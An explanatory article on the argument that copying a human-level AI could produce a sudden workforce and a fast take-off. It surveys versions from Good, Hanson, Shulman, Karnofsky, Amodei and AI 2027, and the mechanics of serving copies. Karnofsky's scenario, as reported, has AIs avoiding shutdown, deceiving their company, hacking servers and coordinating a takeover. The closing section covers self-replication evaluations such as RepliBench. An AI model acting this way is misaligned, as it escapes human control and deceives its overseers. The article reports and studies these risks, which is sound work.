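# Could a human-level AI multiply overnight? The copying argument for an immediate take-off and the charge that it is Hollywood-like

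## What is the claim that a human-level AI could multiply almost at once?

The copying argument is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could transform the world very suddenly. Each skilled person takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a trained AI system is a file that computers can easily copy. The argument is that if a single system could one day do what a skilled person does, its owners could run copies of it on as many machines as they had and command a workforce of millions almost at once.

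Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that a human needs nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades before starting productive work, and that the first eighteen years alone cost 216,000 to 252,000 dollars in the United States. Copying a digital mind, on Sotala's account, costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

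The argument assumes an AI only as able as a person, whereas many accounts of sudden change involve one far more intelligent than any person. The change would come from the number of copies. People who accept the argument think that enough copies could bring on a singularity, a supposed point after which AI-driven change is too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee.

### What there is to copy

Almost all prominent AI systems today are neural networks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes such a network as a set of billions or trillions of numbers, which engineers call weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next piece of a text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and engineers can store them as a file.

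To use a model's stored file of weights, someone has to load it onto suitable chips and run the model, which is called inference. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model, with its own task and its own context (the instructions and documents it has been given, and whatever it has written so far). Thousands of copies can run from the same weights at the same time, one drafting a contract while another looks for a fault in a program.

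Training a model and running it (inference) both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Aguirre puts the compute used to train the leading models of early 2025 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word. At that rate, the lower training figure would be enough compute to run the model for roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens. The whole argument depends on this large difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it for each token.

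The claim concerns a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual task that a person can do from a computer. This is also called "human-level AI", but that term is imprecise. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously in what they can do, so there is no single human level. A machine may also be far better than people in some abilities and much worse in others. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no living person does.

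The copying argument requires only an AI equal to a competent engineer or researcher, provided that it has every skill needed to finish the job alone. A missing skill matters more among copies than among people, because human colleagues cover for one another's weaknesses, while copies share the same weights and so all lack the same skill.

### The seven premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows. The last premise belongs only to the version in which AI takes power away from people.

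1. Some AI system reaches human level.
2. Whoever holds its trained state can duplicate it quickly and cheaply.
3. Hardware to run very many copies already exists at that moment.
4. The total work done grows nearly in proportion to the number of copies.
5. That work yields better AI and still more copies, fast enough for the process to feed on itself.
6. Nothing outside the computers holds the effects back for long.
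7. The copies act together.

The argument depends on all of its premises holding, so it can be weaker than it looks. If each of the first six has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is about 53%.

Premise 2 is remarkable because, as Aguirre notes, an AI system can be copied along with any expertise or knowledge it has acquired. *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese press account of a recent paper on AI that improves AI, says that a top human researcher needs five years of doctoral study and several more of research experience, whereas adding an AI of the same standard takes more inference compute and more instances. When the underlying model improves, every instance can also, in theory, gain the new ability at once, without retraining. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom,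 2020) points out that the owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately replace it with a complete mind of the newest edition, while human parents wait nine months for a baby.

Sotala compares hardware for digital minds to food and medicine for people, because it sets the maximum size of the population. Plenty of it can be expected on the first day, since training a leading model already takes a vast stock of chips, which are still there when training ends. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it, a number he matches to the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He also expects each instance to take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. Researchers call it a compute overhang when the hardware is in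 place before the AI that could use it.

To state premise 4 algebraically, suppose that *n* copies do *n*^λ times the work of one copy. A million copies then do a million times the work if λ is 1, but only a thousand times the work if λ is 0.5. The shortfall when λ is below 1 is the parallelisation penalty, and the argument requires it to be small, at least for the kinds of work that matter.

The most valuable of these, for the argument, is research on AI itself. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the reasoning. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more, and as those copies help to build better successors, the effective workforce grows again. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop like this, in which AI improves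 AI at an accelerating rate. GovAI thinks it could compress years of progress into months or less.

Premise 5 involves two loops, and a person might believe in one without the other. Better methods could enlarge the workforce by letting the same chips run more copies, and could also improve it by making each copy more capable.

Premise 6 concerns everything that does not speed up when the copies do, such as chemical reactions, court cases and the construction of power stations. Amodei qualifies his own picture in a similar way, saying that his fast-running instances may have to wait for the physical world or for the software they interact with.

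The first six premises could all be true even if the machines were loyal, with a million copies working day and night for whoever owns them, each on a different task. Premise 7 turns the argument into one about takeover. Sotala describes a "hard takeoff" in which an AGI gathers advantages and influence so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people have time to react properly. Copies with conflicting aims would find that harder to achieve. One reason to expect them to cooperate is their common origin. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He reckoned that basically ten minds would then decide almost everything.

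### Four things that "multiply" can mean

Much of the confusion about this claim comes from the word "multiply", which can mean more files, more running copies, more output or more intelligence. People can easily move from one meaning to the next without noticing that each step requires an extra premise.

Premise 2 establishes only that more copies of the weights can be made at almost no cost. A company could store the weights on ten thousand disks by the end of the afternoon, but those copies would only serve as backups.

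The company needs chips and electricity to run more copies, so the argument relies on the existing hardware in premise 3. The number of copies is also partly a choice, because the same hardware can run many copies slowly or fewer copies fast. Shulman and Bostrom expect that at low speeds, doubling the speed would roughly halve the number of copies, and that the number would fall more sharply as speeds approach the limits of the technology. The amount of work a million copies can do therefore depends on how fast they run.

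Output is harder to count, because the result depends on whether one compares tokens or finished tasks. Using figures for 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by tokens GPT-5 matched about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Measured by finished tasks, its daily output equalled that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

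Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its analysts warned against reading this as 7 million jobs, because there were many tasks that GPT-5 could not do however much compute it had. They counted workers only for the tasks that the model could already perform, whereas premise 1 assumes there is no such restriction.

Copying a model does not make it more intelligent. Sotala distinguishes intelligence, which measures how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments, from "optimization power", which is its overall ability to achieve them, with allies and resources included. A million copies have far more optimization power than one, but they become more intelligent individually only if their work produces a better model, as premise 5 requires. A large enough organisation of ordinary minds is arguably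 a kind of superior intelligence itself, as a university can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. The argument would then depend on premise 4 and on how well the copies combine their efforts.

### Immediate, fast and slow take-off

Take-off is the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. An immediate take-off lasts hours to days, a fast one months, and a slow one years or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the scale differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of his book on the subject, he calls a transition of minutes to days "fast", one of months or years "moderate" and one of decades or centuries "slow". Someone who rejects a fast take-off in Bostrom's sense may still accept one that lasts six months.

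The claim that take-off would be immediate is logically stronger than the claim that it would happen within months, because anything that happens within days also happens within months, but not vice versa. It also needs much stronger premises. The chips have to be installed, powered and free on the first day, because nobody builds a data centre in a week. The copies have to work well together from the start, without months of trial and error over how to organise a million workers. People and institutions cannot cause even a week's delay.

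The feedback loop is the hardest part of the claim to support. Aguirre sorts the ways AI already helps to improve AI, or soon might, by how long each cycle takes. Better hardware takes years, new models take one to two years, and generating training data with AI systems takes months. Only two of his loops are fast enough for an immediate take-off: AI systems building their own tools, which takes days to weeks, and groups of AI systems finding better ways to work together, which takes hours to weeks. He lists the timescale for AI that improves itself without human help as unknown. An immediate take-off would therefore have to come from changes that need no new chips or long training run, or from a form of self-improvement whose speed is unknown.

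A fast take-off could happen even if all the premises were somewhat false. Shulman and Bostrom describe how, even if the first owners can afford only a few copies, the number could grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint binds, as long as the minds earn enough to pay for their hardware. Over several months, there is time to rent more machines and train a successor or two. The amount of work done may grow much more slowly than the number of copies, and a three-week delay for an experiment or a permit would not prevent a fast take-off. But the feedback loop still has to accelerate. A slow take-off doesn't require even that, since human-level AI, cheap copying, a growing supply of chips and steady research could be enough.

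Someone can therefore believe in the sudden workforce without believing in the sudden take-off. If the first three premises hold, a million human-level workers could be running by the end of the week, but how soon they would become or build something more capable is a separate question.

Critics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, find the picture film-like or speculative. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay directed at Bostrom, calls a leap from below human ability to far above it in days or hours "simply absurd", arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. This objection applies much more to an immediate take-off than to a fast one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* grants that the more "pyrotechnic narratives" may be science fiction, but treats the underlying mechanism, AI that develops better AI, as a serious danger.

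## Who has made the argument, and in what versions?

### Explosions that need no copies

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the copying argument and is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and people would fall far behind.

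In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. In a passage quoted on the blog Afflictor, he reasoned that a greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, so each step would take less time than the one before.

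A single machine would be enough for either argument, provided that it was already cleverer than any person.

### Copied people

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made copying central to his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. The first human-level machines in the essay are uploads, or whole-brain emulations, which are hypothetical software models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Because an upload is software, its owner can make another copy whenever it would earn more than it costs to run. Hanson argues that this copying would lower wages and speed up economic growth.

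Hanson returned to the subject in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" is largely about investors. He expects dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and he expects most of them to fail within a decade. When one group finally produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, its closest competitors are probably no more than a year or so behind. The leader works on cutting costs, which is easy at first and then hard, and some project starts selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. Regulators and customers may take months or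 years to accept them.

After that, firms can quickly build as many emulated workers as they need. The world economy settles into a faster rate of growth, as Hanson thinks it did after farming and industry arrived. He gives no number of copies, because it depends on demand. Nobody takes over the world, because knowledge of how to make emulations leaks to rivals.

Carl Shulman, later Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Shulman starts from the moment when a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay an outsider. Skilled people are then no longer scarce, and only hardware limits the research. He describes the growth of knowledge with a simple equation:

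ds/dt = h × e

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent improving the design, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The loop arises because *e* depends on *s*. As the researchers learn more, more of them can run on the same hardware.

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long, so a doubling time of one year shrinks to about five weeks. But if *e* rises more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last, however much hardware there is. Shulman acknowledges that steady doubling would require a very specific relation between *e* and *s*. He expects an explosion because only thousands of human employees, many of them less able than the emulated experts, would already have been making substantial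 progress. If a government handed over its server farms, many millions of emulated experts could start work immediately at ordinary human speed, and he thinks they would achieve far more even with diminishing returns.

In a comment on Hanson's post, Shulman goes further and imagines a national project whose emulations work a thousand or a million times faster than people, build up their infrastructure over a period of days, and then extend their control to the rest of the planet. At a thousandfold speed, each emulation does nearly three years of work in a day, so this very short take-off relies on the emulations' speed as well as their numbers.

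Hanson objected to Shulman's economics. A project that uses an emulation for its own research gives up the rent someone else would have paid for it, so its researchers are not really cheap. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to make cost-effective emulations, so it would get far more from each dollar spent on research than anyone else could. James Miller, another contributor, pointed out that a rival with a worse design but good prospects could borrow the money to catch up. Shulman agreed, as long as lenders could count on being repaid and on the government not seizing the firm. Both sides assumed a very large population of copies, but they disagreed about how long one project could keep its method to itself. The length of that lead matters for who gains power but much less for how fast the world economy grows.

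Yudkowsky had a different reservation, that the explosion still had to come from better minds. He wrote that emulations are people in silicon, so the scenario was ["just more of the same but faster"](#), not Good's explosion or Vinge's singularity. He added that anyone who understood emulation software well enough to make it a thousand times more efficient, without driving the emulations insane, could also upgrade their minds.

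### Copied machines

Unlike an emulation, which begins as an adult with a profession, an AI system must first become competent through training. Loosemore (2011) applies the copying argument to such a system in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The essay quotes Good's definition but starts the explosion at a lower level, with an AGI that understands its own design and is good enough to work in an AGI research laboratory, not just to do household chores.

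Loosemore calls the cloning of an expert AGI one of the most significant mechanisms of an intelligence explosion. If each clone needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. The explosion would then start slowly and pick up as hardware became cheaper. If the first AGI ran on ordinary machines, the explosion would start at full speed.

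The essay's timescales are much longer than the word "explosion" suggests. The first AGI might double its intelligence in two months if it ran on common hardware with open-source software, or in five years if it needed an unusual and expensive machine with slow-moving owners. Even a rise to a thousand times the human level over a century would count as an explosion of sorts. Loosemore also argues that running the same mind a thousand times faster would be enough for an explosion, even without copies.

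Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ease of copying among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. But the book is better known for a different danger, an AI far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, summarises that danger: such an AI could hack into software across the world, manipulate people, and plan so well that nobody would detect an attempted takeover in time.

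Karnofsky thinks these powers are unnecessary. He imagines a single AI system, developed around 2036, that can do almost any intellectual task a remote worker can do. Its developers could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies might soon number in the billions if they rented more hardware with their earnings and used it more efficiently. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius.

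Karnofsky assumes the most contentious step, that the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity, leaves the reasons for other posts, and asks only whether they could win. He expects the AIs to avoid having their servers switched off by finding property where they could run safely, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them or by making a company believe that its AIs were still working on its projects. He also thinks that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because one system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and then earn the money for more.

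None of this requires a sudden take-off. In his main scenario, the AIs spread through the economy and mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, as rebels often do before a revolution. He describes the build-up as fast but doesn't say how long it would take.

The post thanks Shulman for discussion and uses his image of unused computing power as dry tinder waiting for a spark. Several of these versions therefore have a common source, so their agreement supports the argument less than if each author had reached it separately.

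### The country of geniuses and *AI 2027*

The copying argument became prominent again when the heads of AI companies began to describe what they expected to build. Amodei coined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated the definition in January 2026. He describes copying a model well above the ordinary human level. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can use a computer in every way that a person can. The millions of copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, and groups of them could receive extra training for particular jobs.

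Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. His figures for their speed vary. In his definition, they work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, he mentions hundreds of times but then allows the country only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Even at ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 million people, if numbers and speed simply multiply.

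He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, though he rejects the view that it would inevitably want to. He worries just as much that its owner could use it to seize power, or that peaceful competition from it could cause mass unemployment. His best-known forecast, that AI of this kind could be as little as one to two years away, is about when it will arrive, not how long the take-off would last.

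The most detailed version is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But the company's progress in AI algorithms becomes only four times faster, because research needs more than code and each additional coder contributes less.

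In June, 250,000 copies use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power and experiments use 25%, while algorithms improve at ten times the normal rate. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast. Progress is also about 50 times faster than normal, limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half while the speed-up grows more than twelvefold. Copying gives OpenBrain its initial speed-up, but most of the later acceleration comes from making the copies better and faster.

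In the scenario, stolen model weights are also of little use without the hardware to run them. In February 2027, Chinese agents copy the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, in under two hours. But in August, China's leading AI company is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

In the AI Futures Project's timetable, an AI that can do the work of the best human coder appears in March 2027, and one far better than the best people at every cognitive task appears in December. That is a take-off of nine months, which is fast by the definition used here but far from immediate. The forecasters call the pace of 2027 roughly their median guess and think it plausible that events will move up to about five times slower or faster. At five times the speed, the take-off would last just under two months. They were less confident about the starting date,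 and their individual median forecasts for the coding AI ranged from 2028 to 2030.

### One discovery instead of many copies

A take-off could also be sudden without a large workforce. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that today's language models will never reach AGI, and that researchers will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns roughly the way the human brain does. Once it does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far surpass people, compared with the millions of person-years he attributes to *AI 2027*. The transition could take up to two years, or as little as a single training run.

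Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement is hard and gets harder, but a workforce of copied researchers grows fast enough to overcome this. Byrnes thinks improvement becomes so easy after the discovery that no such workforce is needed, and that self-improving AI would only shorten an already short period. Copies appear at the end of his account, where he compares the result to a million very fast, telepathic and enhanced clones of the mathematician John von Neumann.

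Byrnes considers an objection, in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that also applies to the copying argument. If copying and speeding up a mind are such easy ways to gain ability, developers could use them before any system reaches human level. Large numbers would then partly make up for the weaknesses of early AI, and its influence would grow gradually. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if something holds the new kind of AI back for a long time after it becomes useful, and he cannot see what that would be. His reply depends on research being very easy after the discovery. Someone who expects AGI to come from language models, which companies already run in very large numbers, cannot rely on this reply and has to explain why the last step to human level would make such a difference.

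Byrnes supports his view by pointing to the brain, which shows that some learning algorithm can invent science and run companies. He concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake rarely make sudden leaps of this size. He also does not argue in the essay for his premise that language models will fall short, and people who reject that premise have little reason to accept his timescale.

### How soon, according to each version

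Few of these authors claim that a take-off would happen within hours or days. Shulman's comment about a national project comes closest, but it depends on emulations that think at least a thousand times faster than people. At the short end of Byrnes's range, a system could go from barely relevant to superintelligent within about a week, because of a discovery and without help from copies. He also describes an older scenario, associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team's AI improves itself to superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months. None of them argues that a large number of human-level workers running at human speed would cause a take-off within days.

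| Version | What is copied | How many | Speed of each copy | What follows, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Nothing | One machine is enough | Not part of the argument | Ever better machines leave people far behind |
| Vinge | Nothing | One machine is enough | Not part of the argument | More intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals |
| Hanson, 2008 | Emulated people | As many as the economy needs | Rises with better chips | Faster economic growth, after months or years of adjustment |
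| Shulman, 2008 | Emulated engineers | Many millions | Human speed at first, a thousand times faster or more later | An intelligence explosion, with days for one stage of his most extreme sketch |
| Loosemore | A trained, expert AGI | Hundreds, or far more on ordinary hardware | Up to about 1,000 times human speed later | First doubling of intelligence in two months to five years |
| Karnofsky | Human-level AI | Several hundred million, then billions | About human speed | AI able to defeat humanity, with no set period |
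| Amodei | AI above Nobel Prize level | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | Risks of takeover, misuse and unemployment, with no set period |
| AI Futures Project | AI coders, then AI researchers | 200,000 to 300,000 | 30 to 50 times human speed | Superintelligence in about nine months |
| Byrnes | A new, brain-like AI | About a million, as an image of the result | Far above human speed | Superintelligence in zero to two years, without needing the copies |

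## What does it take to copy a trained AI system?

Hanson, Karnofsky and Amodei all assume that copying a digital worker is quick and cheap. This is easy to check for today's language models, because companies start new copies of them all the time. None of these models can do everything the argument requires, but engineers would probably copy a human-level system of the same kind in the same way. They would store the weights in a file, send it to another machine, load it into the memory of that machine's chips, start a program to run it, and give the copy a task.

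### Storing and sending the file

Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral. The company released the model's weights on 29 October 2026, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Mistral (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.05 terabytes and fits on a single hard disk. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would transfer its 8.4 trillion bits in 84 seconds.

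Ordinary downloads are much slower. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, tells customers to allow one to two hours to download an earlier Mistral model of about 675 gigabytes. At the same speed, Mistral Large 4 would take one and a half to just over three hours.

Sending the file to many machines need not take much longer than sending it to one, because each machine that has it can pass it on. If the number of machines with the file doubled every 84 seconds, more than a thousand servers would have it within 14 minutes and a million within half an hour, assuming that many servers existed and the network could carry the traffic. Engineers already do something similar on a smaller scale. Updating a trillion-parameter model across thousands of chips takes about 20 seconds, according to the documentation for *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), a tool from the Chinese AI company Moonshot.

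Running a model takes a smaller file than resuming its training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports both sizes for a model in the Qwen family. The weights needed to run it took up about 225 gigabytes, while the file for resuming training took up 923 gigabytes because it also held a more precise version of the weights and the training program's records. Saving the larger file took about 70 seconds. Someone with only the smaller file can run the model and could start a new round of training from it, but cannot resume the developer's training exactly where it stopped.

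### Loading the weights and starting the program

A disk is too slow to run a model from, so the chips must hold all the weights in their own fast memory. The cloud company Vultr lists a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and 1.43 terabytes of this memory, or about 179 gigabytes per chip. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs at least six of these chips, and using all eight leaves about 0.38 terabytes free for the computation. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight chips.

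Engineers can change these numbers by storing each parameter more or less precisely. Rounding to half a byte halves the file, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows how this would affect a model of 1.05 trillion parameters, using Vultr's figure for the B200 and Spheron's figure of 80 gigabytes for the older H100.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of file | Time to send at 100 gigabits per second | B200 chips to hold the weights | H100 chips to hold the weights |
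|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 168 seconds | 12 | 27 |
| 1 | 1.05 terabytes | 84 seconds | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 terabytes | 42 seconds | 3 | 7 |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its large models, gives a time of 0.4 minutes for loading the weights. But on a newly assigned machine, the software that runs the model also has to translate its mathematical routines into code for that machine's chips, which takes seconds to minutes for each routine. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) found that loading the weights accounted for only 5–11% of the time needed to start a model from nothing.

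Once a model is ready, it responds almost immediately. *InstantInfer* (2026) found that several popular models began answering a 1,000-token request after 0.08 to 0.81 seconds. When the same models had to start from scratch, startup took at least 99.6% of the total wait, which implies a wait of at least 20 seconds.

An engineer with an idle server and a fast network connection could have a new copy of a trillion-parameter model running within minutes, which is quick enough even for an immediate take-off.

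### Many copies from one set of weights

Most new copies do not need any of these steps, because one loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at once. To write a token, the chips read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. With only one conversation, the reading takes most of the time. A serving program therefore groups conversations together, which engineers call batching, so that it can read each weight once and use it for all the conversations that need it.

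LMSYS (2026), a group that develops serving software, published figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A group of chips serving a single conversation produced about 113 tokens per second, or about 423 when a small model drafted tokens for the large one to check. With many conversations at once, each chip produced 2,808 tokens per second, more than six times what the whole group had produced for one conversation at the faster speed.

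The design of many large models makes batching even more valuable. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into 128 specialised parts. For each token, it uses only four of those parts and one shared part, so it uses about 5% of its parameters. The chips must still hold all of them in memory. With one conversation, most of that expensive memory stores parameters that are not in use, but several hundred conversations together use nearly every part. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives this as a reason to spread a trillion-parameter model over 128 chips and gather requests from all of them.

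Adding a second full set of weights therefore takes much more hardware than running one more conversation on the first set. *ElasticMoE* (2025) notes that an operator who runs a model across many chips may need another 32 to 320 chips to duplicate the whole setup, even if demand has grown only slightly.

Each of these conversations counts as a separate copy, because it has its own task and context. If a server has room, its owner can add another in less than a second without moving any files.

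Each conversation still takes up memory and some of the chips' time. The chips store intermediate results for every token in a conversation's context, so long tasks need more memory than short ones. If 64 copies of Mistral Large 4 shared the 0.38 terabytes left over on the eight-chip server, each would have about 6 gigabytes, and if 1,024 copies shared it, each would have less than 0.4 gigabytes. Each copy would also run more slowly as more were added. Vultr tested large models with up to 1,024 simultaneous requests and found that total output was highest with 512 or more. But when replies also had to arrive promptly, the best number was 64.

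### What a new copy has and what it lacks

A new copy has all the skills and knowledge stored in the weights, but it knows nothing about the job until someone gives it context. Context is cheap to provide. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, and Mistral charges 70 cents to process that many, or 7 cents if its servers have recently processed the same text. An operator could give a thousand copies the same million-token briefing for about 71 dollars.

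The operator can also copy a context that an earlier copy has built up. One copy might spend an hour reading the documents for a legal case, and a thousand more could then start from that point, each answering a different question. No human organisation can duplicate an employee's preparation this way.

Many AI systems also keep notes in files outside the model. An operator can give each copy its own duplicate of the notes, but the duplicates soon differ. If the copies share one set instead, they may overwrite each other's entries.

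The weights do not come with a login to the company's database, a bank account, or permission to change the company's software, so these have to be arranged separately. A thousand copies may need a thousand software licences, or they may all have to share an account with a daily limit. Someone who stole the weights would get the model's general abilities but none of this access.

The operator also has to pay to keep the copies running. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens the model writes. At that price, the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI equates with a person's working day would cost about 50 cents. A million copies writing at that rate would cost roughly half a million dollars a day, plus the cost of everything they read. This model is well below human level, and a human-level one might cost much more or, after a few years of improvements, less.

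### How copies diverge and how they could share what they learn

Two copies with the same weights and instructions may still write different things, because serving programs usually choose each token partly at random. Once the copies work on different tasks, their contexts differ more and more. One may have found out that a supplier is unreliable while another is still planning to buy from it. But their weights stay the same, so a copy loses what it has learned when its conversation ends, unless someone saves the context or the copy has written the lesson down.

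Copies can share what they have learned by writing notes for one another, which works well for small groups. But if a thousand copies each write a 10,000-token summary, the summaries total ten million tokens, ten times what one copy of Mistral Large 4 can take in at once. A person or another AI has to condense them, which loses some of the detail.

Training combines the copies' experience more thoroughly, so that all of them gain from what any of them did. In reinforcement learning, many running copies attempt tasks, a program scores the results, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers periodically send the updated weights back to the running copies, which then produce the next round of attempts.

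Sending out the new weights is no longer much of an obstacle. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting the time to update a trillion-parameter model from 53 seconds to 7.2, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes a system that sends only the weights that changed. Learning takes far longer. In one 12-hour training run by LMSYS, Kimi K3's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Competition problems have known answers, so a program can easily mark each attempt. A month spent running a factory or negotiating a contract would be much harder to score, and that kind of experience may be the most valuable for a human-level workforce to share.

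The copies could instead each change their own weights as they work, much as people's brains change when they learn. This would remove a large part of the advantage of copying, because a thousand copies would soon have a thousand different sets of weights and could no longer share one set through batching. In the Mistral example, each copy would need at least six chips to itself. A method called LoRA is a compromise in which the main weights stay fixed and each copy trains only a small set of additional ones. No one knows whether that would be enough for a system that has to learn a profession on the job. If human-level AI requires deep changes to each copy's weights, the first day's workforce could be hundreds of times smaller than today's methods of serving models would suggest.

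The same difficulty would apply to whole-brain emulations, the copied people of Hanson's and Shulman's scenarios. The main obstacle, though, is making the first emulation, which requires scanning a brain in enough detail, and understanding neurons well enough, to turn the scan into a working model of the person. After that, duplicating the file would be as easy as duplicating an AI system's weights. But since people learn through changes in their brains, two emulations of the same person would differ physically from their first day of work, and the hardware would probably have to run each of them separately.

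### Copies that the system makes itself

The discussion so far has assumed an operator with the right to use both the file and the chips. A system that copied itself without permission would have to get hold of its own weights, find machines to run them on, pay for those machines or take them over, and stop anyone from shutting the copies down. The copying argument does not require unauthorized copying, since a company could create the sudden workforce deliberately. Self-copying matters mainly for versions of the argument in which AI systems escape human control.

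The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities that such an escape would require. They test whether a model can obtain weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its copies running. They test these abilities separately, in controlled settings and often with simulated services. When the Institute first ran them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions, it did so for 9 of the 20.

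According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping control of them. The Institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

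*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025, including the RepliBench paper, and found that their results conflicted. Neither study showed a system continuing to replicate without human help through a realistic series of obstacles.

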